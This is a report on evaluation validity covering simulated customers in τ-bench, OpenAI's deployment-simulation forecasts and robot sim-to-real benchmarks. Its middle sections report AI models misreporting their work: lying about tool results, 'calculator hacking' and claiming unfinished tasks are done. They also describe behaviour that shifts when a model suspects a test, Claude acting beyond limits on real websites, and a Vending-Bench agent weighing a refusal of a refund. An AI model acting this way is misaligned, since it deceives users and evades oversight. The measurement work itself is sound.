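Participants in the study also judged whether the agent had succeeded. They considered it successful in 70.6 per cent of the conversations that τ-bench scored as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33 per cent of those it scored as successes. Some of these disagreements must come from wrong answer keys. But customers can't see the database, so they won't notice if a refund has gone to the wrong card, and they may be happy with one that the policy forbids. A company therefore needs to measure both whether the agent followed the rules and whether the customer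 was satisfied.

### Do the errors multiply?

*Measurement Without Validity* combines the problems with tasks, simulated users and scoring in one formula:

V(total) ≤ V(tasks) × V(simulator) × V(scoring)

Each V is the share of valid information that its stage preserves. If faulty tasks lose 30 per cent of it, an unrealistic simulator 20 per cent and poor scoring 25 per cent, at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75, or 42 per cent, is left. Moderate losses at each stage can therefore add up to more than half of the information. The loss could be greater if one company's models play several roles, because they may miss the same problems.

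The paper presents this as a rule of thumb, and it is hard to make it more than that. Nobody has defined the "share of valid information" precisely enough to calculate it from, say, 24 faulty tasks out of 50. Errors in a score can also offset each other. Tasks that an agent passes by doing nothing raise the score and wrong answer keys lower it, so the final score may be about right even though some of the tasks are faulty.

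The formula is more useful as a warning against repairing only one stage. Correcting every answer key in τ-bench would leave its simulated customers as polite as before. Agreement between raters doesn't solve the problem either, because raters can agree about a conversation that no real customer would have had.

The paper also argues that nobody can currently measure how reliable the scoring stage is for the benchmarks it examined, partly because three of the four use a single fixed rule and so have no second rater for comparison. That seems too pessimistic for τ-bench. Experts with access to the database and the policy could score a sample of conversations by hand and compare their results with the program's. Audits of the answer keys have already done part of this. Such checks are far from routine, however. Of 55 papers on agent evaluation that the author surveyed, 26 gave no chance-corrected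 measure of agreement between raters.

### Why researchers still simulate customers

Testing one model eight times on all 165 original tasks takes 1,320 conversations. In the study by Seshadri and colleagues, people took about nine or ten minutes per conversation. At that rate, testing a single model would take roughly 200 hours. With simulated customers, developers can rerun the test whenever they change the agent. On Princeton's leaderboard, one run of the 50 airline tasks with o4-mini cost about $11.

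People also learn from repeated attempts, get tired and drop out, while a simulated customer starts each conversation with no memory of the last. Measuring pass^8 with human customers would therefore be very hard.

Simulated customers can help a developer choose between two agents even if the success rates differ from those with people, as long as the agent that does better with simulated customers also does better with real ones. Neither study tests this, because each compared people and simulated users mainly with one agent. The ranking might well stay the same when the difference between agents is large. It is less reliable when they are close, or when one agent is unusually good at getting information out of people, since talkative simulated customers don't test that skill.

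Zhou and colleagues recommend that researchers compare many agents using simulated customers, then have people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, and report whether the agents' ranking stays the same.

### Making simulated customers more realistic

In Barres and Dong's telecom tests, the simulated customer can report only what the simulated phone currently shows and do only what its tools allow, so it is less likely to invent a fault or falsely claim to have fixed one. In the voice version, researchers can set how patient the caller is and how often the caller interrupts, and add an accent, street noise or a bad connection. These changes make the tests more realistic, but researchers still need to check each one against real callers.

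Using a better model doesn't reliably make simulated users more like people. Zhou and colleagues combined several measures of behaviour, outcomes and ratings into a score for how closely a simulated user resembled people. The best of the 31 models scored 76.0 out of 100, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. Four models trained to imitate users or other people did not close the gap.

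Telling simulated customers to act more like people has had mixed results. Seshadri and colleagues found that telling the simulated customer to be less polite reduced the gap for some of the groups it represented worst. Zhou and colleagues wrote a longer instruction based on the differences they had found and tried it on 50 tasks. Some habits became more human, but the overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the agent's success rates moved further from its success rates with people. They suggest using one set of human conversations to improve simulated users and another set, with different people and tasks, to check them.

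A test can also leave out the simulated customer, which avoids the errors that one introduces but means the agent never has to find out what a customer wants. *ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a complete written request and more than 300 tools, including those of seven simulated apps. One starting number sets the contents of the apps and when tools fail, so researchers can repeat a run under identical conditions or create a new one. The scoring program counts unwanted changes as well as required ones. Three experienced volunteers completed 93.6 per cent of the tasks, compared with 55.3 per cent for the best model tested, Gemini 3 Flash.

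## OpenAI's deployment simulation, replaying real use before release

Deployment simulation is OpenAI's method for forecasting how often a new model will misbehave once people start using it. The requests come from conversations that people have already had with an older model, and the new model writes only the next reply. In τ-bench, by contrast, a designer writes every task and a language model plays the customer. OpenAI introduced the method in June 2026 in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe it in detail and test it on ChatGPT in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

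The team follows these steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the older model. The team uses only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and software first removes account details and other identifying information.
2. Keep the conversation up to that message, and delete the older model's reply and everything after it.
3. Let the new model answer the message, in a set-up as close as possible to the real ChatGPT.
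4. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. A program does this automatically.
5. Classify every reply. A language model with fixed instructions checks it for each of 20 known types of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or claiming to have finished a task.
6. Use the share of replies that show each type as the forecast.
7. After the release, classify real replies from the new model in the same way and compare.

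Suppose a person asked the older model to look up the populations of three towns and add them. The new model might use its browser tool as a calculator to add the numbers, then present the answer as the result of a search. OpenAI calls this "calculator hacking", and it is one of the 20 types.

The designer of a hand-built microworld has to guess which situations matter. With deployment simulation, common requests turn up often and odd ones occasionally, without anyone having to think of them. The team can also give every candidate model the same conversations. But it loses the control that drew psychologists to microworlds, because it didn't write the rules and can't lengthen a delay or hide a variable to see what changes.

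The chat version is not quite a microworld, since the model acts only once and never sees the result. A real user might argue with a bad answer, or believe it and ask for more. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments, but this did not noticeably improve their forecasts.

### One forecast with numbers

The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. To forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour, the team had it answer messages from the GPT-5.2 conversations.

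In the simulation, the rate of hateful content was 14.3 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.2 and 25.1 for GPT-5.4, so the forecast was an increase. In real use, the rate rose from 17.9 to 39.0. The forecast had the direction right, but its rate for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of about 1.6. Chance explains little of this gap, because a rate of 25.1 means about 50 hateful replies in a sample of 200,000, and chance typically moves a count of 50 by only about seven.

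OpenAI's usual check is a set of difficult prompts, taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. GPT-5.2 produced hateful content in response to 2.1 per cent of these prompts and GPT-5.4 did so for 5.7 per cent, so this test also predicted an increase. But 5.7 per cent is almost 150 times the rate in ordinary use. The researchers used results from three earlier models to convert the 5.7 per cent into a forecast of 18.6 per 100,000, less than half the real rate.

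The table gives rates per 100,000 replies for hateful content and four other types.

| Type of misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

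"Lying about tools" means misstating what a tool returned or inventing a result. The simulation correctly predicted that this would triple. It also predicted rates of fabricated facts and calculator hacking far below GPT-5.2's, but both became more common. The actual rate of calculator hacking was 21 times the forecast.

### How good were the forecasts?

Across three releases, the real rate of a type of banned content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them (92 per cent), compared with seven (54 per cent) for the difficult prompts.

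Three of the prompts' six misses were for extremist content. No model had failed on any of the extremist-content prompts, so these could not be used to predict a change in either direction. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the prompts in seven. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the prompts in 16. The simulation is probably the better guide to direction, but 13 cases are too few to say by how much.

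OpenAI gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, for example, a forecast of 15 or 6.7 is off by that factor. Going by the rates in the paper, simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like the previous model would also have given a median error of about 1.5.

Williams and colleagues report the same comparison less favourably than OpenAI's announcement does. The simulation was closer than an assumption of no change for 11 of the 20 types, but it was no better overall on the statistical measure they had chosen in advance. Among types whose rates changed by at least 1.5, it was closer for 8 of 11. Looking only at these types favours the simulation, because assuming no change is bound to do badly where the change was large, and a developer doesn't know beforehand which types will change that much.

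The method is therefore most useful as a warning. A developer relying on GPT-5.2's record would not have expected lying about tools to triple. But developers also need to know how often a predicted jump is real, and people will doubt warnings from a tool that is sometimes wrong by a factor of 21.

To find the source of the errors, the team had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations. The simulated and real rates should then have matched, except for chance differences. They did not match for the types with the largest errors, so the main problem was the set-up rather than a change in what users asked. With a perfect set-up, the largest error would have been about 2.5. The researchers suspect a difference between their software and ChatGPT's, which they say they have since fixed. Forecasts for later models will show whether the fix was enough.

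The GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind, but the final ones were made after release. The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model came out, then improved the simulation and registered its final forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the real outcomes until the next day. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

The same graders also measured the forecasts and the outcomes. A grader that misses a subtle kind of deception will miss it in both the simulation and real use, so the forecast will look accurate. Agreement between forecasts and outcomes is good evidence of predictive validity, but construct validity depends on how well the graders detect misbehaviour. OpenAI had checked the graders for earlier safety reports. Some rely on the model's written reasoning, which future models may learn to make less revealing.

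Finding new types of misbehaviour is a separate task from measuring known ones. Calculator hacking was new in GPT-5.1, and the automated search would have found it in a simulation before that model's release. It was the only significant new type the team knew of in this period, and it was fairly common, so this success is weak evidence about how well the search would find subtle or rare types.

### Why very rare events are hard to forecast

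A random sample contains few examples of anything rare. The table shows what to expect from 200,000 replies at four different true rates.

| True rate | Cases expected | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| 40 in 100,000 | 80 | Almost zero |
| 5 in 100,000 | 10 | Below 0.01% |
| 1 in 200,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.02 | 98% |

Chance typically moves the estimate by about 11 per cent when 80 cases are expected, and by about a third when ten are expected. When only one is expected, the sample may easily contain none or two, so the forecast could be close to zero or double the true rate. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

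The researchers add half a case to every count because a failure that doesn't appear in the sample may still have a true rate above zero. If a sample of 200,000 replies contains no cases, the forecast is 0.25 per 100,000. This adjustment lets the calculation work when the count is zero, but it can't distinguish a failure that happens once in a million replies from one that never happens.

Such failures can still matter, because a one-in-ten-million failure would occur about ten times a day in a service that answers 100 million messages a day. The team would have to replay 100 million messages to expect ten examples in a simulation.

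Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from conversations where failures are likely, then adjusting the measured failure rate to match normal traffic. Suppose a dangerous failure happens only in conversations about one subject, which make up a thousandth of all traffic. Replaying 200,000 of those conversations would produce as many examples as replaying 200 million random ones, and the team would divide the resulting rate by 1,000. This works only if developers already know which subject to sample. To find rare failures that nobody suspects, they still need people who deliberately try to make the model misbehave.

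### Can the model tell that it is being tested?

Evaluation awareness is a problem for any safety test. If a model behaves well because it has noticed the test, its score is a poor guide to how it will behave with customers. Noticing the test can also push a model toward worse behavior, as with the Vending-Bench agent that considered refusing a refund because its customer was simulated.

Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in three ways. First, they showed a finished conversation to a fresh copy of the model and asked whether it came from real use or a test. Second, they searched the model's reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. Third, they searched for "metagaming", which is any reasoning about how someone might check or grade the model's work.

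| Source of the conversations | Called a test when asked | Mentioned an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests of scheming | 100% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests of cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The model recognised nearly every traditional test, usually from obvious signs such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests were from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

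We should expect the close match between 5.1 and 5.4 per cent, because a simulated conversation is a real one with a new last reply. The match shows that the new reply does not reveal the simulation. But GPT-5.2 had also written the earlier replies in these conversations, and a newer model might notice that they don't sound like its own. GPT-5.4 was forecast to mention being tested in 2.7 of every 100,000 replies and actually did so in 2.2, so at least this measure gives no sign of the problem.

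The simulated rates of the other two measures are slightly lower than the real ones. A reply to the forum post *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that this is because unexpected tool errors make models suspicious.

The 26.8 per cent figure for tests of scheming, which check whether a model will deceive or sabotage, combines 15 sets of tests. One set, with a rate of 44 per cent, supplied more than half of the samples, so the combined figure is less typical than it seems. In eight of the sets, the model never mentioned an alignment test, although it could identify nearly all of them when asked. A model can therefore be able to recognise a test without thinking about it while working.

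### Does awareness change behaviour?

Williams and colleagues also had a language model rate, from 0 to 100, how much metagaming affected each decision. The average rating was 72.7 in tests of cheating, 50.5 in tests of scheming, and 0.05 in simulated conversations. These ratings are based on the tested model's written reasoning, which may not reflect what actually caused its decisions.

Some evidence from other models suggests that awareness of being tested makes them behave better. According to a news report by Upstox, Anthropic found in 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 generally complied more with safety expectations when it suspected a test. Anthropic called the effect moderate and did not think the effect was hiding important problems. But in September 2026 Anthropic described a simulated test in which newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated.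 Anthropic was cautious about how far this result applied to the real world.

So awareness of being tested may make a model's score too good or too bad. A model may be more careful if it thinks it is being watched, and less careful if it thinks nothing around it is real. Correcting the scores afterwards is hard because a tester would have to know which belief the model held and how strongly it affected each decision.

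Counting how often a model mentions a test probably misses some of its awareness of being tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, measured how the internal activity of six open-weight models differed between prompts that announced a real user and prompts that announced an AI evaluator. They then used this difference to distinguish ordinary chat messages from benchmark questions. Given a random example of each, the best version of this measure for each model picked out the benchmark question more than 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

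The models mentioned being tested in at most 6.1 per cent of their replies, and the strength of the signal hardly predicted which ones. Artificially strengthening the signal in four of the models made them mention tests more often, so it has some influence on what models say. The study did not measure whether the signal also made them more honest or better behaved. The signal may also partly reflect differences in style, since benchmark questions don't read like ordinary chat.

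Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. Deployment simulation avoids much of this problem by removing most of the signs of a test.

### Coding agents and simulated tools

A coding agent is much harder to replay than a chat. One request can lead to hundreds of tool calls that read files, run programs or contact other services. If the new model runs a command that the older one never ran, there is no recorded response to give it.

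Letting the agent use live tools isn't a safe alternative, because it could cause the harm the test is meant to forecast. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes how Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the real-world impact was minimal, but *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

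OpenAI instead has a second language model make up the tools' responses. The team tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's own employees had used Codex, its coding agent, with GPT-5.4. It replayed the last part of these sessions with GPT-5.5 to forecast how the newer model would behave inside the company. The simulator had four kinds of help:

- a record of what happened in the original session
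- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in a sealed environment where the simulator could run commands
- a searchable database of tool calls and responses from other sessions
- access to network services that let it read information but not change anything

Suppose an employee asked the agent to repair a program, and in the original session the program timed out when first run. If GPT-5.5 runs the same command, the simulator can return the same timeout. If GPT-5.5 opens a different file, the simulator can return its contents from the copy of the code. If GPT-5.5 tries to post a message to a colleague, the simulator can look up what a successful post usually returns and reply in that form without sending anything.

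Reproducing the timeout matters because agents often start to misbehave when a tool fails unexpectedly. A simulator whose tools always worked would make an agent look better than it is. As the new model departs further from what the older one did, the original record becomes less useful and the simulator has to invent more of the tool responses.

To test the simulator, Williams and colleagues showed a judge, also based on GPT-5.4, the start of a session and two endings in random order, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. When the simulator had no extra help, the judge picked the simulated ending in 11.6 per cent of pairs. With all four kinds of help, it did so in 49.5 per cent, about what guessing would produce.

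This is a large improvement, but it shows only that this judge could no longer tell the difference. The simulator and the judge were based on the same model, so they may share blind spots. However, the team made the test harder by improving the instructions for both over eight rounds.

A fake response can look realistic and still change how the agent behaves. To check for this, the team replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself, and OpenAI says the rates of misbehaviour were "just about" within the margin of error of the real ones. The team forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories. Williams and colleagues do not compare this forecast with GPT-5.5's later behaviour, so the evidence for coding agents is weaker than for chat.

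### A version built on public conversations

Researchers outside OpenAI can't replay ChatGPT users' private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, could work instead. WildChat's collectors gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for permission to publish their chats.

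The researchers drew about 100,000 of these conversations, had newer OpenAI models write the last reply, and compared the results with real use. There was good reason to expect this to fail, because the conversations were two to three years old. About two-thirds had no more than two user messages, and in 3 per cent the user wrote only a greeting. People who know that a chat will be public may also avoid sensitive subjects.

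Forecasts from WildChat were worse than those from private data but still had some use. Across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found an average error of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations. Using WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 63.9 per cent of the time. Sheahan and Carroll also found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to its real rate, although the model that wrote the replies in WildChat could not have shown it.

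Six types of misbehaviour are most closely related to agents, including lying about tools and claiming that unfinished work is done. The errors for these types were about 37 times as large as for the others. WildChat is therefore a poor basis for testing agents, where realistic tests are most needed. Outsiders also can't usually read a model's full reasoning, but hiding it from the grader raised the average error only from 3.6 to 4.0 for the types of misbehaviour that depend on that reasoning.

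Researchers can also use public conversations to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. For 11 of these models, they compared the resulting ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for creating test scenarios about deception and other serious risks. The two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order.

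The results from ordinary chats and from invented scenarios about serious risks agree surprisingly closely. This could mean that a model's everyday behaviour is a good guide to how it acts when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll raise the less encouraging possibility that Petri's overall scores mostly reflect everyday faults such as made-up facts. They don't know which explanation is right. An OpenAI model may also favour replies from other OpenAI models.

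### What replaying old conversations leaves out

Old conversations contain few of the requests that people will make once a model can do something new. If a new model can manage a bank account, for instance, its developer can't learn from last month's chats how it will behave when doing so. The team checked its forecasts only for GPT-5 models released within months of each other, which is a fairly mild test of how well the method handles change.

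Users also adapt to a new model, and what they ask varies for other reasons. Rates of misbehaviour often changed more from week to week under the same model than from one model to the next, though changes to ChatGPT's instructions may have caused some of the weekly change. The researchers think using only the most recent conversations would probably reduce the error.

The simulation has a bigger gap with long sessions, because the older model has already written every earlier reply when the new model takes over. The new model therefore never has to deal with its own earlier mistakes. Some of the worst failures in Vending-Bench began with one wrong belief about a delivery, which the agent then acted on for weeks. A simulation that replays only the last reply, or the last part of a coding session, would rarely show how such a failure develops.

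The ChatGPT forecasts also exclude business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and programs that use OpenAI's models directly. Misbehaviour could be more or less common in these uses, and the published results don't show which.

Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the main study, because the company can't hand over private conversations, but it has begun to let a few outsiders work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first assessors. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. An outside team with enough access could score a sample of real and simulated replies with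 its own graders to check whether the forecasts depend on OpenAI's graders.

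## Robots and smart-home devices, checking simulated results on real hardware

A robotics team can run the same control program in a simulator and on a real robot, then compare the results. Roboticists call the difference between the two the sim-to-real gap.

Researchers put up with the gap between simulated and real results because tests on real robots are slow. Someone has to put the objects back after every attempt, watch for accidents and record what happened. In *RobotArena ∞*, Jangir, Zhang and colleagues (2025) mention a study in which researchers placed a T-shaped object by hand in 20 starting positions for each program they compared. Robots also wear out, and a robot running an unfinished program may break a plate or its own gripper.

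*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) says that most studies report success rates from only 20 to 40 trials on real hardware. If a program succeeds in 10 of 20 trials, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent. In a simulator, a team can run thousands of trials, many of them at once, and start every program from exactly the same position.

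### What is hard to simulate

Tileworld always gave its simulated robot the position of every object, but a real robot arm has to estimate positions from camera images, which change with the light. A simulator for such an arm has to reproduce those images, including shadows and reflections, and calculate what happens when surfaces touch. Whether a can slips out of a gripper depends on friction, which researchers usually estimate from the material instead of measuring. Soft objects such as cloth are harder to simulate because they change shape when the robot grips them. Jangir and colleagues give plugging a charger into a socket as an example of precise contact that is still hard to simulate.

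Delays also matter because a real motor responds a moment after the command, while many simulators pause until the program decides what to do. People may be the hardest part to simulate, since someone can move a cup while the arm is reaching for it. None of the robot-arm tests described here includes a person.

### SIMPLER

Researchers have long trained robots in simulation and then tried them on hardware. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) did the reverse in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*. They took control programs that had learned from real robots and tested them in a simulator called SIMPLER. They wanted SIMPLER to be just realistic enough that a program which did better on the real robot would also do better in the simulator, so they did not try to copy the real scene exactly.

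To make the simulated arm move like the real one, they replayed recorded commands and adjusted the stiffness and damping of its joints until its hand followed the recorded path. Before this adjustment, the simulated arm missed a drinks can that the real arm had picked up with the same commands.

The researchers placed a photograph of the real background behind the simulated objects to make the scene look right, a method they call green-screening. They also copied colours and textures from photographs onto the objects and the robot arm. These changes worked only in combination. In a test with a drawer, new textures without the real background did not improve the ranking of programs, and a realistic drawer and background with an unrealistic arm made the ranking worse. The researchers suspect that an inconsistent picture disrupts the programs.

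In SIMPLER, the control program Octo-Base was much more sensitive to the simulated arm's appearance than another program, RT-1-X. Octo-Base never succeeded when the arm had its original colours, but succeeded in 29.3 per cent of trials with one of the adjusted versions. To check whether this difference would carry over to a real arm, the researchers wrapped one in several kinds of gift paper, and Octo-Base's performance again dropped more than RT-1-X's.

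Across three kinds of task and six control programs, simulated and real success rates had an average correlation of 0.92. A common shortcut, measuring how closely a program's movements match recorded demonstrations, had a correlation of only 0.31 with real success rates.

### Ranking programs and predicting success rates

A simulator can help a team choose between programs even if its success rates are wrong. The table shows invented results for four programs on a real robot and in two simulators, one too strict and the other erratic.

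| | Real robot | Strict simulator | Erratic simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| Program B | 76% | 42% | 50% |
| Program C | 40% | 22% | 60% |
| Program D | 20% | 10% | 26% |
| Pearson correlation | | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| Spearman rank correlation | | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Mean maximum rank violation | | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Average error, in points | | −25.5 | 0 |

The Pearson correlation is close to 1 when simulated scores rise in a nearly straight line with real ones. The Spearman correlation uses only the order of the programs. Each simulator puts one pair in the wrong order, so both have a Spearman correlation of 0.80. But the strict simulator only swaps A and B, which are almost equally good, while a team using the erratic simulator would choose C over the far better B.

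Li and colleagues devised the mean maximum rank violation to separate harmless mistakes from serious ones. Each program's score is the largest gap in real performance between it and any program that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, or zero if there is none. The measure is the average of these scores. For the strict simulator, the scores are 4, 4, 0 and 0 points, an average of 2 points, or 0.02. For the erratic one, they are 0, 36, 36 and 0, an average of 18 points, or 0.18.

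The strict simulator is better for choosing between programs, but a factory relying on it would conclude that A fails more often than it succeeds. The average error reveals this problem. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), a paper on simulated tests of surgical robots, reports this measure as the "mean bias error", alongside the correlation and the rank violation. The average error can also mislead, because the erratic simulator's large errors cancel out to give an average of zero.

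SIMPLER ranked programs better than it predicted their success rates. In the drawer test, the mean maximum rank violation was only 0.05 in the best set-up, but simulated and real success rates still differed by 13.6 percentage points. Changing the can's weight or the friction in the simulator shifted success rates by up to 15 per cent, but the simulated results still agreed strongly with the real ones.

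A correlation can also be high because some tasks are easy and others hard in both simulation and reality, even when the simulator cannot distinguish between the methods. *H2RBench* (2026), which tests how well robots learn from human demonstrations, computes its correlations over 16 combinations of method and task, so it also reports rank violations within tasks. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) warns that the Pearson correlation is unstable when all the programs are about equally good, because small chance differences in the real results can change it a lot.

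### From a filmed scene to a ranking

SIMPLER's pasted backgrounds work only with a fixed camera, but many newer robot arms have a camera on the wrist. *AutoEval* (2025) describes a real robot that resets and scores its own trials, and reports that this robot's results matched tests run by people more closely than SIMPLER's did.

Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PolaRiS*, build a three-dimensional copy of the scene, so they can show it from any angle. In one of their tasks, the robot has to put all the food on a table into a bowl. They go from the real table to a ranking as follows:

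1. Film the scene for two to five minutes, moving slowly so that the camera sees every surface. A printed board with a known pattern gives the software the true scale. Film the robot separately.
2. Use software to turn the video into a large set of small coloured discs and a solid surface. The discs produce the camera images, and the physics engine uses the surface to calculate collisions.
3. Attach the discs that represent the robot to the parts of a simulated arm, so that they move with it.
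4. Photograph the food and the bowl. A generative model makes three-dimensional objects from the photographs and fills in the sides that they don't show.
5. Put everything together, estimate the objects' weights and write the scoring rule. A program gets partial credit for reaching for a piece of food, lifting it, and placing the first and second pieces in the bowl.
6. Train each control program briefly on a mixture of real recordings and simulated demonstrations from other scenes.
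7. Run each program 50 times in the simulated scene and rank the programs by average score.
8. Run each program 20 times on the real robot, have a person score the trials by the same rule, and compare the results.

Building a new scene takes less than 20 minutes of a person's work and usually less than an hour in total. Across six scenes, simulated and real scores had an average correlation of 0.9, and the lowest for any scene was 0.81. Nearly all of the same programs succeeded 90 to 95 per cent of the time in LIBERO, a popular simulator with hand-built scenes, although their performance on real robots ranged from poor to good.

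Each scene's correlation is based on only about five programs. With five programs, the 95 per cent confidence interval around a correlation of 0.9 runs from about 0.1 to 0.99. Good results in six scenes make a chance match less likely, but all six scenes used the same programs, so the results are weak evidence of how well PolaRiS would rank programs of a very different design.

The brief training in step 6 also complicates testing, because a company that wants to test a finished program has to alter a copy of it first, and the alteration might help some programs more than others. Without the training, the simulator could not rank the programs accurately, and with too much, the correlation fell again. The simulated demonstrations came from 15 other scenes, so the programs could not simply memorise the test.

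Jain and colleagues combined simulated and real conditions to find out whether the images or the physics caused the gap. A program's performance did not drop when it received real camera images but the arm's movements were simulated. It fell by about 25 per cent across three tasks when the images were simulated and the arm moved for real. The images were the main problem for this program and these tasks, but physics could easily matter more for folding a shirt or plugging in a charger.

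### Scenes made from a single picture

RobotArena ∞ needs even less human work than PolaRiS. It builds each simulated scene from a single frame of an existing robot video. An AI model identifies the robot and the objects, and other software reconstructs each object's three-dimensional shape and position. The AI model also estimates physical properties such as material. Jangir and colleagues produced about a hundred scenes this way and tested six control programs in them.

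The programs did much worse in scenes from video collections they had not been trained on. Changing the background or moving the objects also lowered their scores. These tests would be tedious on real robots, because someone would have to rebuild every variant by hand for every program.

A vision-language model, which can interpret pictures as well as text, scored how far each attempt got. People also watched pairs of videos and chose the better attempt, making 8,749 comparisons. The researchers turned these choices into a ranking with a model that gives every program a strength θ:

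P(A preferred to B) = θ(A) / (θ(A) + θ(B))

For example, if A has three times B's strength, people should prefer A in 75 per cent of decisive comparisons. The ranking from people's choices matched the automatic ranking exactly.

This agreement is evidence for the scoring but not for the simulator, because both the people and the model judged simulated videos. Automatic judges do not always do this well. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of how well 13 such judges could tell successful robot attempts from failures. The best reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would give 0.5.

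Jangir and colleagues compared RobotArena ∞ with a real robot on only one task, putting a carrot on a plate. Two programs succeeded in both settings and a third failed in both. This agreement is encouraging, but one task is far too little to validate a hundred scenes.

All the programs scored higher in SIMPLER's four scenes than in 70 RobotArena scenes from the same video collection. Jangir and colleagues think SIMPLER's small selection of scenes makes programs look better than they are. RobotArena's automatically generated scenes could also contain more errors than SIMPLER's, which would make good programs fail. Without trials with real robots in a sample of the 70 scenes, nobody can tell how much each factor contributes to the difference in scores.

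### Video models as simulators

Some teams replace the physics engine with a model that generates video. The model takes a starting image and the control program's movements, and produces the next images. The program responds with new movements, and the cycle repeats until the attempt ends. Setting up a new scene may require only a photograph or a written description, and nobody has to specify friction or weight.

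Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) tested Google's robot control programs in a simulator based on Veo, Google's video generator, in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*. Jain and colleagues call the results promising, but point out that the test covered a narrower range of scenes than they think a general evaluation needs.

Jain and colleagues tested Ctrl-World, an openly available video model. Its videos often showed false outcomes when the robot touched an object, which made the attempts hard to score. It also ranked programs badly, with a mean maximum rank violation of 0.22.

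A realistic video can still be a poor test of a robot's program, because the score may depend on a few frames in which the fingers either close around a handle or just miss it. A model that tends to show successful grasps, because most of its training videos do, can make a bad program appear to work. Better images did improve PolaRiS, but even its versions without textures gave fairly good correlations with real results once the programs had trained on similar images.

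### Correcting a simulator with a few real trials

A team doesn't have to choose between many biased simulated trials and a few expensive real ones. Badithela and colleagues combine them in a method called SureSim. The team first runs a small number of trials in pairs, with the same objects in the same positions on the real robot and in the simulator. It then runs many more trials in simulation only. In the simpler of the method's two versions, the estimate is:

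estimated real success = average of the extra simulated trials + average of (real − simulated) in the paired trials

Suppose a program succeeds in 70 per cent of 1,000 extra simulated trials, and 40 paired trials turn out as follows.

| | Succeeds on the real robot | Fails on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds in simulation | 20 | 6 |
| Fails in simulation | 2 | 12 |

In the 40 paired set-ups, the program succeeds 26 times in simulation (65 per cent) and 22 times on the real robot (55 per cent). The real rate is 10 points lower, so subtracting 10 points from the overall simulated rate of 70 per cent gives an estimate of 60 per cent. This is higher than the 55 per cent from the real trials alone. The paired set-ups were a little harder than average in simulation, so the real result was probably a little low as well.

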